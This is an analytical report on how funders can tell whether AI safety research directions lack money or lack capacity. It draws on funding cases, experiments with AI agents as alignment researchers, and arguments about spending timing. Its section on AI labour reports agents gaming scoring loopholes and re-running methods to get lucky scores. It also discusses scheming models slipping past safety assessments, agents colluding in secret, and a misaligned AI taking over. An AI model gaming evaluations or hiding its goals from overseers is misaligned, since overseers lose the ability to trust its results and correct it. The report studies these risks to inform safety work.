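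A hiring condition might also reward a group for taking mentors from neighbouring groups. Resolution also covers some experimental work, but filling 80 posts mainly from alignment theory would take most of the people in that field.

#### The effect on other groups

Resolution's founders acknowledged this risk in their launch announcement. They wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help start organisations was already making it hard to spend money well, and that they might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. They also do not plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring. In the mentor model, Resolution could raise the rate at which mentors leave other groups without training juniors to replace them.

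Its founders think these people can combine their work much faster in one building than in separate groups, which might exchange ideas only every six months. That would leave time for few exchanges if superintelligence arrives within a few years. For example, singular learning theory might identify when in training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, and scalable oversight might help decide what to change it to. Research directors will choose their own subjects and staff, so that working in a large organisation doesn't lead everyone to take the same approach.

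Resolution also has a small budget for grants to other groups, and has promised to recommend smaller organisations to funders. Its founders are talking to organisations that focus on training researchers. These measures could make up for some of the lost mentoring, but money is of limited use to a small group whose most experienced member has just left for Resolution. It would help more if Resolution let some senior staff spend a day a week supervising juniors elsewhere.

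### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Money on offer | Who came forward | Spent or awarded | Result so far | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Over $5 million raised in 2018 | Nine new researchers by early 2020 | About $17 million, 2018–2020 | Main project "largely failed" | Low promise or poor execution |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million committed in 2021 | Over 350 applications in 2024 | £4.2 million, 2022–2024 | Too early to judge | Unclear priorities, too few good proposals and reviewers |
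| Open Philanthropy's call | About $40 million, or more | No published count | No published total | No overall assessment | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Over 800 applications | £27 million to 60 projects | Too early to judge | No obvious limit on spending |
| ARIA's cancelled award | £18 million | Up to five teams in the first phase | None of the £18 million | Cancelled | Advances elsewhere made the work less valuable |
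| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million conditionally | Founders from AISI and Timaeus | Hiring under way | Too early to judge | Possibly a shortage of experienced researchers |

The number of applications was a poor guide to where money was short. CAIF had at most £1.57 million for over 350 applications in 2024, or about £4,500 per application. The Alignment Project had about £34,000 per application, yet it awarded all of its money while CAIF left more than half its budget unspent. Most of CAIF's applicants wanted a grant but had not proposed the research CAIF was looking for.

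Spending is not much better as a measure of success. MIRI spent its money and hired almost everyone it had planned to, but abandoned the main project. ARIA spent none of the £18 million, which was probably the right choice. CAIF would have looked more successful in 2024 if it had lowered its standards and funded five more proposals, but that might have done less good than waiting a year and writing a clearer call.

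The cases suggest that some limits can be removed quickly. CAIF made more than twice as many grants in the first part of 2025 as in all of 2024, apparently without any large increase in the number of researchers in its field. It had mostly changed its own process, and a funder can rewrite a call for proposals in a few weeks. MIRI, by contrast, did not get the results it wanted after three years and a doubling of its team. Its theory may have been wrong, which a funder cannot fix so quickly.

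These six cases are also unrepresentative. MIRI, CAIF and Resolution had each found a generous funder before the events described here, and staff at the other three programmes chose subjects they considered promising. No one has offered $10 million a year to tiny directions such as natural abstractions or brainlike-AGI safety, so the sample may leave out some of the directions that could best use extra money.

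## Can AI labour replace the missing researchers?

A direction with three researchers can't hire and train ten more this year, but it can rent AI agents today. If those agents can run experiments and prove theorems, a funder can buy research work without waiting for new researchers. In the model introduced at the start, AI labour would raise c, so the direction could use more money each year.

AI labour is cheap enough to be worth considering. In one experiment described below, an agent cost about $22 an hour, including computing power. At that rate, $10 million would keep 52 agents running day and night for a year, or about 17 for each of the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda. Those three would still have to give the agents useful work and check the results.

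### What AI agents have done so far

Anthropic has tested agents on alignment research twice in 2026. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

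The 97% overstates the agents' success, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep the version of a model that scored highest, even if by luck. When Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new data, one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other only on mathematics. The researchers also tried a successful method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, since they tried only one way of reading the model's preferences.

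In the broader August experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each team had up to 48 hours. For all ten behaviours, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements also held in models up to 4.7 times as large.

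Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts.

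They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the result probably looks better than it is. The researchers also didn't test whether any of these improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

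Some of the August results are less encouraging for neglected directions. Left to themselves, the agents mostly followed the dominant literature, and on one problem 98% of their methods took the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review at the start of a run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. This is weak evidence because they tried it only once, but a direction with few published papers would presumably give agents a poorer start.

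People can steer agents away from common ideas. In April, agents that each began with a different, loosely described direction explored more widely and scored higher than agents without one. In August, two extra agents could use a method only if an AI judge found it novel enough. Their winning methods were more novel than the human ideas, but only one of the two did better in the behavioural audit.

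### What changes when a problem is exact

In 2026 AI models disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős thought that for points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The problem had resisted mathematicians for decades, but nobody had to explain to the AI what would count as a solution.

Resolution builds its plans on a similar advantage. Its founders argue that theory suits automation because proofs filter out false progress better than experiments. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not only the cases somebody tried. As a rule of thumb, they consider a proof worth a thousand experiments and even an incomplete proof worth hundreds. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that models are also better at tasks with answers a computer can check, so theory could speed up more than experimental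 work.

A proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem matters, though. Agents could quickly produce a hundred correct proofs about networks that don't exist. Resolution admits that current models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Its founders want to gather experts, give them many chances to exercise this judgement, and collect data that models could learn it from. They also plan to test their theories by experiment, because the proofs will be about simplified versions of AI systems.

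Little of alignment theory is as well defined as the Erdős problem. Only one of the Alignment Research Center's problems, the one about random networks, is ready for outsiders to work on, and the hardest part of eliciting latent knowledge still has no formal definition. Outside theory, the ten behaviours in the August experiment have usable benchmarks, but these are only proxies for how a model behaves in the world.

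The missing definitions may be easier to find than this suggests. Irving told 80,000 Hours that few strong mathematicians have tried, so some may need only fairly simple mathematics. For example, nobody has a good mathematical description of an AI that combines fast calculation with rules of thumb, and he thinks researchers could make progress on one within six months to a year. If they did, agents could start on the conjectures that followed. This is a founder's hope for his own organisation, and he says all its bets are long shots.

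### Errors that nobody catches

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against relying on AI systems as researchers. Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of Resolution's founders, helped write it.

The argument assumes that the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their research must produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next AI system is to be scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Nobody can measure this directly, because releasing the system to see what it does could be catastrophic. Researchers must study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the real system. People may be systematically wrong in these judgments, and an agent that learns from their feedback will learn their mistakes.

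Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to catch:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
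- Agents that share a model and training data also share blind spots.
- A safety assessment may draw on far more papers than people can compare.
- Some of the arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Irving told 80,000 Hours that alignment may be different. If a company makes a mistake while trying to make an AI more capable, it gets a weak model, notices the problem and fixes it. But a mistake in aligning a superintelligent AI could let it take over, and nobody could then correct the mistake.

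Shared blind spots also limit what money can buy. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is scheming, and a funder pays for n papers, each with an even chance of detecting scheming if it is present and no chance of a false positive. If none of the papers detects scheming and the papers are independent, each one halves the odds that the model is scheming.

Now suppose that every paper relies on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, none of the papers can expose a scheming model. The chance that a scheming model would pass all n tests is

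L = 0.1 + 0.9/2ⁿ

and the chance that the model is scheming, given that it passed, is L/(1 + L).

| Papers that find nothing wrong | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

The last 90 papers add almost nothing, however cheap they are. The funder would do better to pay someone to test the shared assumption, or to support a direction that doesn't depend on it. This is a good reason to fund some neglected directions even if agents make the popular ones very productive.

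Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for judgements that people can't reliably check. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, and the other is to break a hard judgement into parts people can check. Neither is ready, because the first requires a way to predict what carries over, and existing methods for the second don't handle related uncertainties well. They suggest testing agents on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended, so that the answers are known.

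The paper presents an argument, not measurements, and acknowledges that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily. Its warning applies most strongly to the final assessment of a very powerful system. Someone who wants to know whether a conjecture in learning theory is true can use an agent's proof without trusting the agent.

### Tools and problem statements

AI labour helps most with a shortage of tools. Coding agents can now write and run experiments that a small group once needed engineers for. Anthropic has also released the system its agents used in August, so other groups can adapt it.

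But agents need tests that are hard to cheat. In April the researchers tried to close every loophole, but the agents found several unexpected ones. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score went up. In August a monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running the same method to get a higher score by chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that the shortage in alignment research is shifting from people who can propose and carry out ideas to good tests.

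AI labour mostly doesn't fix a shortage of clear problems, although agents make it easier to try out a definition. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving imagines theorists experimenting with definitions while agents generate conjectures, prove them or find counterexamples. In the Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge, staff had to think of the counterexamples themselves, and agents might now do some of that work. Someone still has to notice when a definition survives every attempted counterexample only because it no longer describes the original worry.

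### Mentors

The evidence on mentors is mixed. In the August experiment, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste or just a large enough variety of attempts. When a computer can score each attempt within an hour or so, trying 150 ideas may well replace a mentor's advice, but a theorist who needs months to find out whether one idea works can't try that many.

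Organisations interviewed by MATS Research reported that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. Seniors noticed and corrected poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accepted it and somebody later had to rewrite the code. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who can start new research agendas to become more valuable within two years.

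These impressions date from late 2025 and mainly concern software, and agents have improved a great deal since. If the impressions still hold, AI labour makes each mentor more productive but also more sought after, so AI companies would have even more reason to hire mentors away from small directions.

Agents could also disrupt the training of new mentors. In the earlier example, there were five mentors with three juniors each, and the number of mentors grew by 20% a year. If each mentor replaced two of their juniors with agents, growth would fall to zero. If they replaced all three, the direction would lose 10% of its mentors each year and have one or two left after a decade.

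How much it matters to keep training juniors depends on when superintelligence arrives. Irving thinks it will most likely arrive within two to three years, in which case a junior who starts a three-year training period today may finish too late to help. If it takes ten years, a direction that stopped training people would be badly short of researchers. A funder who doesn't know which to expect has good reason to pay for some juniors as well as agents.

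### Judges

AI labour worsens the shortage of people who can judge research. A researcher who spent an hour reading about each of the 1,601 methods from the August experiment would need 40 working weeks. Chen and colleagues made the task easier by requiring agents to write a short paper on each method before seeing its results. A second AI then compared the paper with the code. This helps a reader see what an agent did, but Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to measure whether the methods worked, and in a direction without benchmarks people have to judge that themselves.

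Persuasive errors could make AI research a poor use of a funder's money. The earlier reviewer was right 80% of the time, and the grants they approved returned 1.5 times the funding bar. Suppose the same reviewer now judged AI research, again with only 10% of it good, and persuasive errors got half of the bad work approved. Only 15% of the approved work would then be good, and the return would fall to 0.75 times the bar.

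Proof checkers remove part of the burden of checking AI research, since they can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. The rest of the work poses a dilemma that Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the original paper on eliciting latent knowledge, described to 80,000 Hours. People slow the AI down if they check all of its work, but they may give it enough power to take over if they don't.

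### Should a funder wait for better AI?

If AI labour is about to improve a great deal, a funder might do better to save money for it. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do most AI research and progress accelerates sharply, rather than before it. Philanthropists' investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold in the meantime. AI that can truly substitute for people would also end the hiring problem that stops organisations from growing quickly, and donors could direct it to subjects they consider neglected.

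MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30–50%. It points out that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all philanthropic funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, the same donor's $10 billion could be about 1% of what others give each year. New organisations also take time to work out what to do and earn trust, and donors need practice at giving away large sums. Manifund runs a regranting programme, so it would benefit from earlier donations.

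Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a reader under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects more strongly. He thinks money will matter much less by the time of the explosion, because people will either have lost control already or have plenty of funding. MacAskill has a different worry about his own argument, which is that good philanthropy may depend on learning from one real-world attempt after another, and extra AI labour can't speed that up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's experience fits this, since it learned how to write a better call for proposals only by running an unsuccessful one.

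Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this question before today's agents existed, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively recommended that funders spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3%.

When a small direction can absorb only limited funding, the arguments for spending now and for saving partly concern different portions of the money. Suppose a funder has set aside $10 million for a direction that can use only $1 million this year. The other $9 million would do too little good now, so the funder loses little by saving it, and AI labour may make it useful later. The first $1 million should be spent now, because it pays the people who can define problems and design tests for the AI agents.

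Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* recommends this kind of preparation for research on the broad strategic questions that advanced AI raises. Its suggestions include benchmarks, software for AI researchers, training for the people who will manage them, and a willingness to spend well over $100 million on running models. Forethought thinks this could bring useful AI research on those questions forward by three to six months. An alignment direction would need much the same preparation, and if Irving's forecast is right, there are at most two or three years to complete it.

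## How can a funder tell a capacity limit from misallocation?

A direction with a capacity limit and one that funders have overlooked can both have a small budget and a shortage of good proposals, so a funder can't use either sign to tell the two apart.

### The case for spending little

A promising direction can still deserve a small budget. If only a handful of people could do good work in it this year, however much a funder paid, the good proposals soon run out and further money goes to weak ones. Weak projects take up mentors' time, and funding them teaches applicants that a vague proposal is good enough, whereas unspent money will still be available next year.

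Some funders have looked for good proposals and found few, as Favaloro did when searching for technical grants that Open Philanthropy had missed. Muehlhauser's account in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* is stronger evidence of a capacity limit, because his team had already identified dozens of projects it wanted somebody to start and had received no good applications for many of them. His team works on governance, but Resolution's founders describe a similar shortage of experienced people in alignment.

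Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Most of these writers were recruiting, so they had a reason to stress the lack of people. A better check is under way in Coefficient Giving's new Project Tailwind, which lists organisations the funder would like founders to start. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the project's funding range as $200,000 to more than $200 million. If few good founders come forward for sums like these, lack of money will be a poor explanation for the shortage.

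### The case that neglect causes the shortage

People consider likely funding when they choose a research subject, years before they write a proposal. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had one person working mainly on technical safety grants, and that person held off on open calls because nobody could have kept up with the applications. A mathematician who was curious about alignment that year had little reason to spend a month on a proposal, let alone two years learning the subject. A funder who later counted the proposals would have found few, and might have concluded that the direction couldn't use more money.

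People apply when a funder offers money. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications. The much smaller Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI that accepts correction, including work on the shutdown problem. It promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for 2026, and more than 100 people applied to its first round.

In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving argues that AI companies have left theory badly underexplored because tinkering with experiments kept working for them. He now runs a theory organisation, so he has an interest in this view. Even if he is right about the past, it doesn't follow that theory could use much more money today.

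### How the loop works

Suppose 30 researchers could each write a good proposal in a direction, but it would take them a month. Each would apply only if the chance of funding were high enough, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 60%. The funder has no specialist in the direction, so it recognises and funds only 10% of good proposals. At those odds, five of the 30 researchers apply.

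The funder would hire a specialist if it saw at least ten good proposals a year. It sees five, so it doesn't hire one, the odds stay at 10%, and five people apply again next year. If it hired a specialist anyway and the odds rose to 50%, 25 people would apply, enough to justify the hire. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same 30 researchers.

Now compare a direction in which only five people could write a good proposal, and all of them apply whatever the odds.

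| | Chance of funding | Good proposals if 30 people could write one | Good proposals if only 5 could |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specialist | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Specialist | 50% | 25 | 5 |

The funder can't tell these directions apart until researchers believe their odds have improved. It could promise two rounds in advance, name a reviewer who knows the subject, and see who applies. If many of the new applicants already have the skills they need, low expectations were keeping them away.

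The loop also has a slower form. Perhaps only five people could write a good proposal because nobody paid to train any others. Neglect would then have caused the shortage, but the direction still couldn't use $8 million this year. Whether the shortage still exists matters more to the size of this year's grant than how it arose.

Supporters of a direction can blame neglect for any disappointing result, so the funder and the researchers should agree beforehand on what would count against that explanation. For example, if two well-publicised rounds with a competent reviewer brought in no more good proposals, low expectations would no longer be a good explanation. Testing for the slower form of neglect takes longer, since training a mentor may take three years.

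### Five tests

| Test | Result that suggests a capacity limit | Result that suggests misallocation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals left unfunded after an open call | Few or none | Many that clear the bar | Good researchers may not have applied |
| Posts advertised at higher pay | They stay empty | People new to the direction fill them | The employer may be too choosy, or may hire from a neighbouring group |
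| Output per person after a group grows | It falls and stays low | It holds up | Newcomers need time, and good research is hard to count |
| Where delay arises | Funders wait for applicants | Applicants wait for funders | Discouraged applicants don't join a queue |
| Small sums for mentors, problem statements or tools | New applicants arrive | Little changes, because good applicants were already waiting | Interest may be rising everywhere |

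**Unfunded proposals.** In a round that closed in July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new funder, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so about 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost another $1.8 million. But reviewers make mistakes, and if only 31% of the endorsed projects were good, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who was right 80% of the time, about 18 of the 58 deserved money.

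A good proposal may also fall below the funder's bar. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, which isn't misallocation if those bets are better. But a call for proposals can miss people who could do good work. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that a funder who waits for proposals needs every applicant to have two skills, which are roughly thinking of the right project and being the right person to carry it out. A funder could instead introduce someone with a good idea to someone who can run a project.

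**Higher pay.** An empty post shows that no candidate met the employer's standards, but those standards may be wrong. When Coefficient Giving extended a deadline for grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, one commenter doubted that it had fewer than ten qualified candidates per post. The commenter argued that an employer who leaves a vital job open over a vague lack of "fit" isn't short of talent. Employers could address this by defining a good enough candidate in writing before they raise the salary. If they then fill the post, the funder should ask where the new employee came from, since a hire from another group in the same direction adds nobody to that direction.

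A funder can compare a group's output before and after it grows. Suppose a group of five produces ten useful results a year, then grows to ten people and produces 16. Average output per person has fallen from 2 to 1.6, but the five newcomers added only 1.2 each. If the funder requires one result per added person, the expansion was worthwhile. If it requires 1.5, the group grew too much, even though its overall average is still above 1.5. The funder should wait a couple of years before judging, because newcomers produce little at first and slow their mentors down. AI agents complicate the comparison by raising everyone's output during the same period.

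A funder can see where a project was delayed by recording when the applicant had the idea, applied, got a decision and filled the posts. If the project took two months to write up, five to get a decision and seven to hire for, faster decisions would save at most five of the 14 months.

Average decision times hide large differences between applicants. Coefficient Giving allows up to three months for its open calls on training and events. Yet it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Delays caused by too few founders also overlap with delays caused by too few grantmakers. Muehlhauser says that grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time searching, so some of the shortage of founders is a shortage of grantmakers.

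Giving a small sum first is the most useful test for a neglected direction because the money does some good while the funder learns. If $100,000 for a clear problem statement brings in ten capable people, the direction had a capacity limit that was cheap to loosen. If nobody new turns up, the funder may have paid for the wrong thing, or the direction may have little promise. More people are applying to work on AI safety in general, so a rise in applications to one direction means little unless it is compared with that trend.

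### When applicants know what the funder wants

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals shows how a large funder can make unfunded proposals unreliable as evidence. Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone considering more than one area to avoid those with a high bar, and ideally to choose one of its favourites. This was helpful advice, but it means that a lack of proposals in the high-bar areas is almost no evidence of how many people wanted to work on them.

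Suppose 20 researchers each have a good idea in a high-bar area. Twelve of them propose something acceptable in a favoured area instead. Of the other eight, five expect a rejection and don't apply. Three apply, and one gets a grant. The funder sees only two good proposals go unfunded, although 19 of the 20 ideas have no money. The favoured area also seems to have 12 more keen researchers than it does.

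A funder's preferences matter more when it supplies most of the money, because researchers have fewer other places to take their ideas. Students and employers also plan around those preferences, and the effect outlasts any single call for proposals.

The funder could ask each applicant what they would have proposed if every area had the same chance of funding. Applicants would exaggerate, since their answers wouldn't commit them to anything, but a large gap between their answers and their proposals would still be some evidence of misallocation. The funder could also set aside a tenth of the budget, or $4 million of a $40 million call, for areas that it doesn't rank, and let specialists in those areas choose the grants.

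### Alignment theory

The unfunded proposals are weak evidence of misallocation. UK AISI turned down 41 finalists for the Alignment Project, but didn't report in its announcement how many worked on theory or came close to winning. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of its 100 or more applicants, but there is no count of how many of the others were good.

Resolution is now running something close to the pay test. Its founders say in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that they pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, although they won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer. If their recruits come mainly from universities and companies, money was part of the problem. If they come from small theory groups, the grant will have added few people to alignment theory. Daniel Murfet, one of the founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics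 to work at Timaeus well before this grant, so at least one established mathematician moved before funding on this scale was on offer.

MIRI's expansion says little about output per person, because most of the results stayed private.

How long applicants wait depends on who they are. Tsimerman waited 12 days and Resolution six weeks, so funders aren't holding up well-known leaders. Less established people have a harder time. UK AISI is unlikely to run a programme like the Alignment Project in 2026, and Resolution doesn't plan to take on researchers who need much mentoring. Resolution's founders have asked for ideas on how the field could create something like postdoc positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

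The Alignment Research Center's contests drew many outsiders with small sums, but it is unclear how many of them later looked for full-time work in theory.

Alignment theory therefore seems to have both a capacity limit and misallocation. It is short of people who can lead a group, and a large grant can't produce them quickly. It probably also has university researchers and younger people who could use modest grants now and have nowhere obvious to apply. The evidence for the shortage of leaders is stronger, because the people trying to hire them report it directly.

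### Multi-agent safety

Multi-agent safety deals with risks that arise when many AI agents interact, such as secret collusion. It had a clear capacity limit in 2024, because the Cooperative AI Foundation received too few suitable proposals to spend its money.

The joint call of 2026 will show whether this has changed. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, so $10 million would pay for about 33 projects at the top of the smaller range or ten of the largest. Applications closed in August, and on 1 November applicants were still waiting for the funders to announce winners. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, also hadn't announced winners for two other AI safety calls whose decisions were due in the summer.

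The evidence on small sums is better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications for 16 places, although the foundation's impact report gives that year's applications as 150. The rise from 177 to 240, about 35%, is encouraging, but applications to MATS have been growing by more than 50% a year, so much of the extra interest may be in AI safety generally.

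If 30% of the 240 applications were relevant and of high quality, as in the first year, there would be 72 good applicants, of whom 58 missed out. Paying those 58 the $40,000 a year that the foundation offers its top-ranked fellows would cost about $2.3 million a year. But many of the fellows already have a place and a supervisor at universities such as Harvard, MIT and Oxford, so funding more people like them may change what researchers study more than it adds to their number. That may be what a neglected direction needs, and the universities' supervisors provide mentoring at little cost to the funder.

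A lack of money clearly limited one programme for a time. The foundation-supported fellowship in Cape Town had funding for only six fellows at one point but ended up with ten, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*.

Some earlier spending may also be starting to produce mentors. In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to help set up Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and Conitzer mentored on the Cape Town programme. Claude Formanek, one of the foundation's PhD fellows, worked on the programme as a research manager. Conitzer could probably have mentored without the grant, so Formanek's case is more informative, but two people are too few to show a trend.

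None of these figures covers vacancies at higher pay or output after growth. The most likely diagnosis is a capacity limit that has begun to ease, with plenty of students but perhaps still too few people who can run their own projects. That diagnosis will be out of date if the joint call leaves many good proposals unfunded.

### What to do about each diagnosis

If funders have overlooked the direction, the right response is to fund the work. University researchers in alignment theory are reasonable candidates. They need a recurring call for proposals with a known opening date more than they need a very large sum.

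**If a direction lacks something other than money, the funder should pay for that first.** Before funding a problem statement or a raise for mentors, the funder should decide what result it expects, such as five good applicants from outside the direction within a year.

**A funder that can't tell the two apart can stage the grant**, as Resolution does. Schmidt Sciences stages its grants differently, paying for long projects through a series of one-year gifts that depend on progress. Staging protects the funder, but it can also leave posts empty and make the direction seem short of people. Some universities can't advertise a postdoc until they have all the money for it, and a good candidate may prefer a secure job elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences will pay several years in advance if a university can show that it requires full funding before advertising.

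A better approach is to add posts in stages rather than extend each post in stages. A funder could guarantee funding for two researchers for three years, which would cost $1.8 million at $300,000 per researcher per year, and promise money for four more if the first two do well. Any hiring condition should count only people who are new to the direction.

**Funders should leave a direction alone if even the first dollars would do little good, or if someone else will pay for the work.** Applicants to the joint call on multi-agent safety are asked to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, since companies that sell AI agents have their own reasons to fix some of the risks. A funder who turns a direction down should record why and ask for a one-page update each year, so that a mistaken refusal doesn't become permanent.

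### Is it better to wait or to waste money?

All these tests take time. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need months or years to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than the same amount in two years. It also thinks that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within the next few years.

A rough calculation shows when a funder should put up with waste. Suppose it can spend money on a direction now, with a share u doing useful work, or spend two years finding mentors and clear problems, after which 90% would be useful. Let h be the chance each year that advanced AI arrives and makes later research worthless. Waiting is better if

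0.9 × (1 − h)² > u

| Share of the money wasted now | Spend now if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|
| 25% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 53% |

Irving expects superintelligence within two to three years. A 50% chance of arrival within two and a half years is equivalent to about a 24% chance each year, which would justify wasting nearly half the money. A 50% chance within ten years is equivalent to about 7% each year, which would justify wasting at most about 22% of it.

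The calculation makes waiting look worse than it is because it ignores that a funder can pay for mentors and problem statements in the meantime. It also favors spending now by assuming that research done shortly before advanced AI arrives is still useful. Short timelines also change which inputs are worth buying, because a PhD fellowship may finish too late, while a problem statement or a piece of software could help within months.

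Urgency excuses wasted money more than it excuses harm to a research direction. A funder that pays for a theorem that turns out to be useless has lost some money, but if its grant pulls the only mentor out of a small group, researchers in that direction can do less in the years that matter most.
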